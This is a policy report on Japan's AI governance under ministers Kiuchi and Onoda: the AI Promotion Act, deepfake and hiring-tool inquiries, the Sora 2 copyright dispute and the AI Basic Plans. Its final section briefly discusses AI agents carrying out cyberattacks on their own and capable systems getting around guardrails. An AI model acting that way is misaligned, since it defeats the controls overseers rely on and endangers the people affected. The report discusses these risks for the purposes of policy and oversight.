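Kiuchi's economic security portfolio dealt with the risk that a country's trade and technology expose it to pressure from others. In June 2025 he warned that the risks of economic liberalism now rivalled its benefits, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Economic liberalism no longer working,’ international officials warn* (2025). The article was about trade and critical minerals, but the argument also applies to AI, since a country that depends on foreign AI services could lose access to them in a dispute. In 2021, before he joined the cabinet, Kiuchi had signed a letter by legislators about China.

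The slides on AI reflect this concern by calling for Japan to maintain its own research and development. They also promise work on trustworthy AI suited to Japanese culture and habits. They do not explain how universities should protect sensitive research while recruiting abroad, although Kiuchi was responsible for both.

Kiuchi's plan for catching up could at first make Japan more dependent on foreign AI. On 19 September he told the panel that Japan had fallen behind in using, developing and investing in AI, and that it should begin by using AI and then produce its own innovations. Since foreign companies supplied most of the generative AI in Japan, many new users would begin with foreign products, and their fees would help pay for the next foreign models. Ito advised the panel to keep several models in use, including Japanese ones, so that the country would not rely too heavily on any one.

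Rules that make AI easy to develop can also help foreign competitors. In June a member of the AI Strategy Council had complained that Japan's rules let companies from any country train AI on existing works. The member said American and Chinese developers were quickly training models on Japanese manga and anime, while Japanese companies held back out of consideration for the artists.

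## The first weeks of the Act: the headquarters, hiring tools, sexual deepfakes and copyright

Kiuchi began preparing the ministries for the AI Promotion Act before the Diet had passed it. On 14 May 2025, two days before the upper house took up the bill, he chaired the second meeting of the interministerial group on AI. According to the Cabinet Office, he opened by relaying what Prime Minister Ishiba had said in April at a lecture on generative AI at the University of Tokyo. Ishiba wanted the bill passed quickly, more use of AI in the regions, a review of rules and customs that hindered it, and faster work on "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines.

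The Digital Agency asked every ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and keep track of how its staff used AI. The Financial Services Agency reported that financial firms mostly used generative AI for office work, such as summarising documents, and rarely to serve customers. In closing, Kiuchi told the officials that lower house members had raised the issue of deepfake pornography.

At the AI Strategy Council on 2 June, Ishiba set a deadline of autumn for the headquarters and a new expert panel, and winter for the AI Basic Plan and the guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office. The Basic Plan was to explain how AI would change daily life, especially outside the big cities.

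### Kiuchi's four priorities

Kiuchi became the first minister in charge of the AI Strategic Headquarters when the Act took full effect on 1 September. JST's *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025), a translated news report, quotes a statement he made before the headquarters first met. He called efforts over the next year "extremely critical" because global competition in developing and applying AI had intensified dramatically. He added that a plan and guidelines would not be enough without adequate budgets, and he listed four priorities:

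- Vigorous promotion of the use of AI.
- Creation of Japan's own strengths.
- Development of AI infrastructure.
- Development of trustworthy AI.

He did not say how much money would be adequate. The plan's timing mattered because the Japanese cabinet normally settles its draft budget in late December. A plan finished by then could support the ministries' budget requests, while a later one might have to wait a year.

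Koichi Hamano, who ran the secretariat that served Kiuchi, shared the minister's sense of urgency. He told the expert panel on 19 September that the next year or two would be very important, according to the Cabinet Office. Kiuchi's warning may well have started with the officials.

### Twenty minutes on 12 September

The headquarters met for the first time on 12 September, for 20 minutes. The Cabinet Office's minutes summarise remarks by 13 ministers and Ishiba, and Kiuchi passed on comments from two absent ministers. That left little time for debate, and the headquarters approved the proposals as drafted. Most ministers described their own ministries' work. The defence minister, Gen Nakatani, said that AI now decided the course of battles, and the farm minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, mentioned a generative AI for agriculture.

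As minister for intellectual property, Kiuchi called for an approach that would both protect it and encourage its use. As minister for AI strategy, he also promised to review the basic plan at least once a year and asked the other ministries for proposals.

Ishiba told Kiuchi to build the plan around four themes: using AI, creating AI, making it more reliable and working alongside it. The first three cover Kiuchi's priorities, with Japan's strengths and AI infrastructure both falling under creating AI. Ishiba added the fourth. He said that AI would greatly change jobs and industries, and he wanted the plan to deal with the laws and social arrangements this would require. Kiuchi's list did not include employment, but he discussed it with the expert panel a week later.

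The headquarters also created a council of senior officials, chaired by the minister for AI strategy, to coordinate the work. The Cabinet Office's founding document lists members from across the government, including the police, the Fair Trade Commission and the privacy regulator. Kiuchi already chaired a similar group, so the new council mainly gave existing cooperation a formal basis under the Act.

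Ishiba had announced on 7 September that he would resign, so the ministers knew that another cabinet would probably finish the plan they were starting.

### The expert panel of 19 September

The new panel had 16 members, several of whom had sat on the AI Strategy Council or the study group. Kiuchi told them that Japan had fallen behind and needed a "counteroffensive", a word Ishiba had used the week before. Kiuchi wanted the first plan by the end of the year.

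He also said that strengthening the AI Safety Institute was extremely important, because the public was worried about AI's risks and because leadership in AI governance could improve Japan's international brand. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, had just asked for it to become the command centre of Japan's AI safety strategy.

Kiuchi left the meeting for other official duties after six members had spoken. The members who raised deepfakes, bias, children's development and copyright all spoke after he left, and the minutes contain no reply from him on these subjects. His officials stayed and took notes.

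Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University and one of the later speakers, asked the government to check whether existing laws could handle AI's risks in all fields, including deepfakes and employment. He also wanted a specific code of conduct for developers of large general-purpose models, based on the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's code. Fukuoka, the lawyer from the study group, asked for more staff and money for the AI Safety Institute and for a discussion of third-party certification.

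### AI in hiring

In his September statement, Kiuchi named AI in recruitment and sexual deepfakes as two risks that officials had begun to examine without waiting for the headquarters. He said both had come up in the Diet. The Cabinet Office gave the headquarters the first results on 12 September and treated the work as part of the research that Article 16 requires.

Employers can use AI to sort applications, score recorded interviews or predict which candidates will stay. Developers often train such systems on an employer's past decisions, so the systems can repeat the prejudices in those decisions. If a company has mostly promoted men who never took a career break, a system trained on its records may give low scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers, even if it has no data on anyone's sex. Arisa Ema warned more generally on 19 September that AI learns from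 existing social structures and could further disadvantage people who are already vulnerable.

Several Japanese laws apply to hiring whether a person or a machine makes the selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act bans sex discrimination in recruitment, other laws restrict discrimination by age and disability, and the privacy law governs the handling of applicants' data. Discrimination is hard to prove, however, because a rejected applicant usually sees neither her own score nor anyone else's. The EU's AI law addresses this by classing recruitment systems as high-risk and requiring documentation and human oversight, but Japan's AI Promotion Act has no equivalent provisions.

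The officials found that companies in Japan could already buy AI that supports job interviews, pay assessments and staff assignments. Only some employers used these functions, but the officials expected more to do so. They proposed to keep gathering facts and to consider measures "if necessary".

The published summary has no finding on whether any system treated applicants unfairly. To find out, officials would have to compare results for different groups of applicants, but employers or suppliers can refuse to provide the necessary data without penalty.

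By the following summer, the government had added little about hiring tools to its plans. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), dated 14 July, the government promised to study where AI replaces workers and where it complements them. That research concerns the number and kinds of jobs, and would not show whether software was unfairly rejecting applicants.

### Sexual deepfakes

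Some apps let users turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate, colleague or stranger into a realistic sexual image of that person. Once the image is online, others can copy it faster than the victim can have it removed, and proving that it is fake does not undo the humiliation. On 12 September Junko Mihara, the minister for children's policy, told the headquarters that such images of children were violating their rights.

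For this inquiry, officials examined the apps, the harm to victims and the spread of the images. They concluded that anyone could now easily make a sexual deepfake, and feared that the problem would grow, partly because a non-profit organisation in the field was learning of more cases. As with hiring tools, they promised further fact-finding, but they said they would consider "necessary measures" without the "if" they had used for hiring. The government had apparently accepted that sexual deepfakes required some response.

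The laws that Kiuchi had cited in the Diet have gaps:

- The Penal Code bans the distribution of obscene material, but the offence depends on what an image shows and not on whether the person in it consented. Victims may also be able to rely on the law of defamation.
- The child pornography law protects real children. An image of an invented child falls outside it, and a real child's face on an artificial body is a harder case.
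- The "revenge porn" law covers private sexual images that someone has photographed or filmed, which fits poorly when a computer has generated the body.

The inquiry's September 2025 summary contains no proposal to close these gaps and no advice for app makers. In January 2026 the government asked X Corp. to improve Grok, but global publicity about Grok's images would probably have forced some response even without the inquiry.

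The plan of July 2026 does not mention sexual deepfakes by name. It offers victims only general help, through the government's promises to keep young people safe when they use AI and to expand advice services for people whom AI has harmed. The government was more specific about unauthorised copying of a person's voice, which affects voice actors and other performers. It promised guidance on civil liability and a review of whether to amend the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

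### Sora 2 and the "irreplaceable treasures"

On 30 September 2025, a month after the Act came fully into force, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates videos with sound from written instructions. Users were soon sharing clips that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*.

Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported that Kiuchi told a press conference on 10 October that the Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI the previous Monday to take measures against copyright infringement. He promised to keep responding to concerns about intellectual property while "taking into account the situation of businesses that use AI". Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content*, which relied on the Japanese outlet ITmedia, includes his best-known remark,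 in which he called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures that we can be proud of around the world".

Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, gave more detail on television two days later. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the government had asked OpenAI for an opt-in system, in which the company gets permission before its users can generate a character. Under an opt-out system, users can generate the character until its owner objects, so a small studio has to keep watching for copies of its work. Taira also wanted a way to pay rights holders and a procedure for deleting videos at their request.

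Kiuchi cited no statute in the remarks these outlets quote, and his request was not an order. Japanese copyright law generally lets developers train AI on existing works, but a generated video can infringe copyright if it reproduces a protected character. The Cabinet Office cannot enforce copyright, so the character's owner would normally have to sue.

Akihisa Shiozaki, an LDP lawmaker, suggested using Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act to demand details of Sora 2's design, filters and moderation, according to *Japan sends warning to OpenAI over Sora 2 anime videos*. Article 16 would have allowed officials only to open an inquiry, ask for the information and give advice, although The Decoder described his suggestion as a threat of legal action.

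OpenAI responded to the complaints with plans to offer rights holders an opt-out, reveal more about its training data and strengthen its filters, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*. Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025) reported that the company was also exploring ways to share revenue. The opt-out was less than Taira had asked for. The other steps partly met the government's requests, but rights holders and the public were complaining too, so it is hard to say how much the Japanese government influenced the response.

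The episode fits Kosterit's argument that concern for reputation can restrain large companies even without fines, but it is a poor guide to how the maker of an anonymous deepfake app would respond.

Kiuchi left the post 11 days after his press conference, with the wider problem unsolved. On 4 November Yohei Sadoshima, who runs a creators' agency, told the expert panel that American AI companies were settling the rules through litigation while Japanese publishers and game companies did little more than complain. He wanted the state to decide how to deal with American and Chinese AI content. According to the Cabinet Office, Kiuchi's successor agreed that the private sector could not handle the problem alone. In the July 2026 plan, the government promised to promote payments to rights holders and develop services that advise on infringement by generative AI.

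### Kimi Onoda and the first AI Basic Plan

Kimi Onoda took over AI strategy on 21 October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi formed her cabinet. Onoda's newsletter lists almost the same portfolios that Kiuchi had held, plus a new one on foreign residents. Kiuchi stayed in the cabinet as minister for economic and fiscal policy and Japan's growth strategy, according to 日本時事新聞.

At her first panel meeting, on 4 November, Onoda kept the year-end deadline and the word "counteroffensive". Two members objected to the word. Ema thought foreigners might misunderstand it, and Yuko Harayama said it made Japan look like a country trying to catch up, even though some developing countries saw it as a model. The English version of the 2026 plan uses the milder phrase "recovery push".

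Onoda also spoke of a recent visit to Takaichi by the American AI company Anthropic, which had signed a cooperation agreement with the AI Safety Institute. She wanted to strengthen the institute and attract private investment in trustworthy AI. She emphasized the institute more than Kiuchi had, but he had already called in September for strengthening it.

The headquarters approved the draft plan and the guidelines in a ten-minute meeting on 19 December, according to the Cabinet Office. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. The plan followed Ishiba's four themes, which the government kept in the July 2026 revision.

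| Kiuchi's aim in September 2025 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Basic plan and guidelines by winter | Both adopted in December 2025 |
| Review of the plan at least once a year | Second plan after less than seven months |
| Adequate budgets | Responsible ministries named, but no budget for each measure |
| More use of AI | A government AI service for 180,000 public employees |
| Japan's own strengths | Priority for robots and for AI built for particular industries |
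| AI infrastructure | Plans for data centres, chips, electricity and a new national supercomputer |
| Trustworthy AI | Promises of more staff and testing at the AI Safety Institute |
| Action on hiring tools and sexual deepfakes | Neither named in the second plan |

The new government thus kept Kiuchi's timetable and all four of his priorities. This is only weak evidence of his influence, since the same secretariat served both ministers and most of the panel stayed on. In the second plan, however, the government admitted that Japan's gaps with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. Kiuchi could hardly have prevented this in the seven weeks between the Act's full entry into force and his departure, but it makes his warning about the critical year look reasonable.

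### Safety and alignment research in the plans

Safety became more prominent after Kiuchi left. In November, Murakami told the panel that her institute had fewer people than its British counterpart. She also said longer-term policy should prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Ikegai suggested setting numerical targets for the institute's staff and budget by comparison with other countries. On 19 December, an LDP subcommittee also used the British institute as its benchmark. It wanted AI developers around the world to commission the Japanese institute to test their most advanced models before release.

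The government adopted part of this agenda in July 2026, promising to recruit more technical experts for the institute and to evaluate highly capable models for threats to national security. The main reason was the spread of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The government warned that one malfunction could set off others and cause large-scale failures, and that agents could carry out cyberattacks on their own. It called for technical standards for building "control functions" into the design of models, and for guardrails to block or limit what a system does.

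These measures address some of the concerns about loss of control that Kiuchi's slides had left out, but they differ from the alignment research that both Diet committees had requested. A guardrail may stop a system from carrying out a harmful action, whereas the goal of alignment research is to produce systems that do not pursue harmful actions. The distinction matters most for very capable systems, which may get around a guardrail in ways their designers did not foresee.

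More than a year after the committees' request, the second plan, which is the government's main AI strategy, still does not mention alignment research. In November 2025 the education ministry listed research on the safety of generative AI among its contributions to the first plan, and some of that work may qualify as alignment research.
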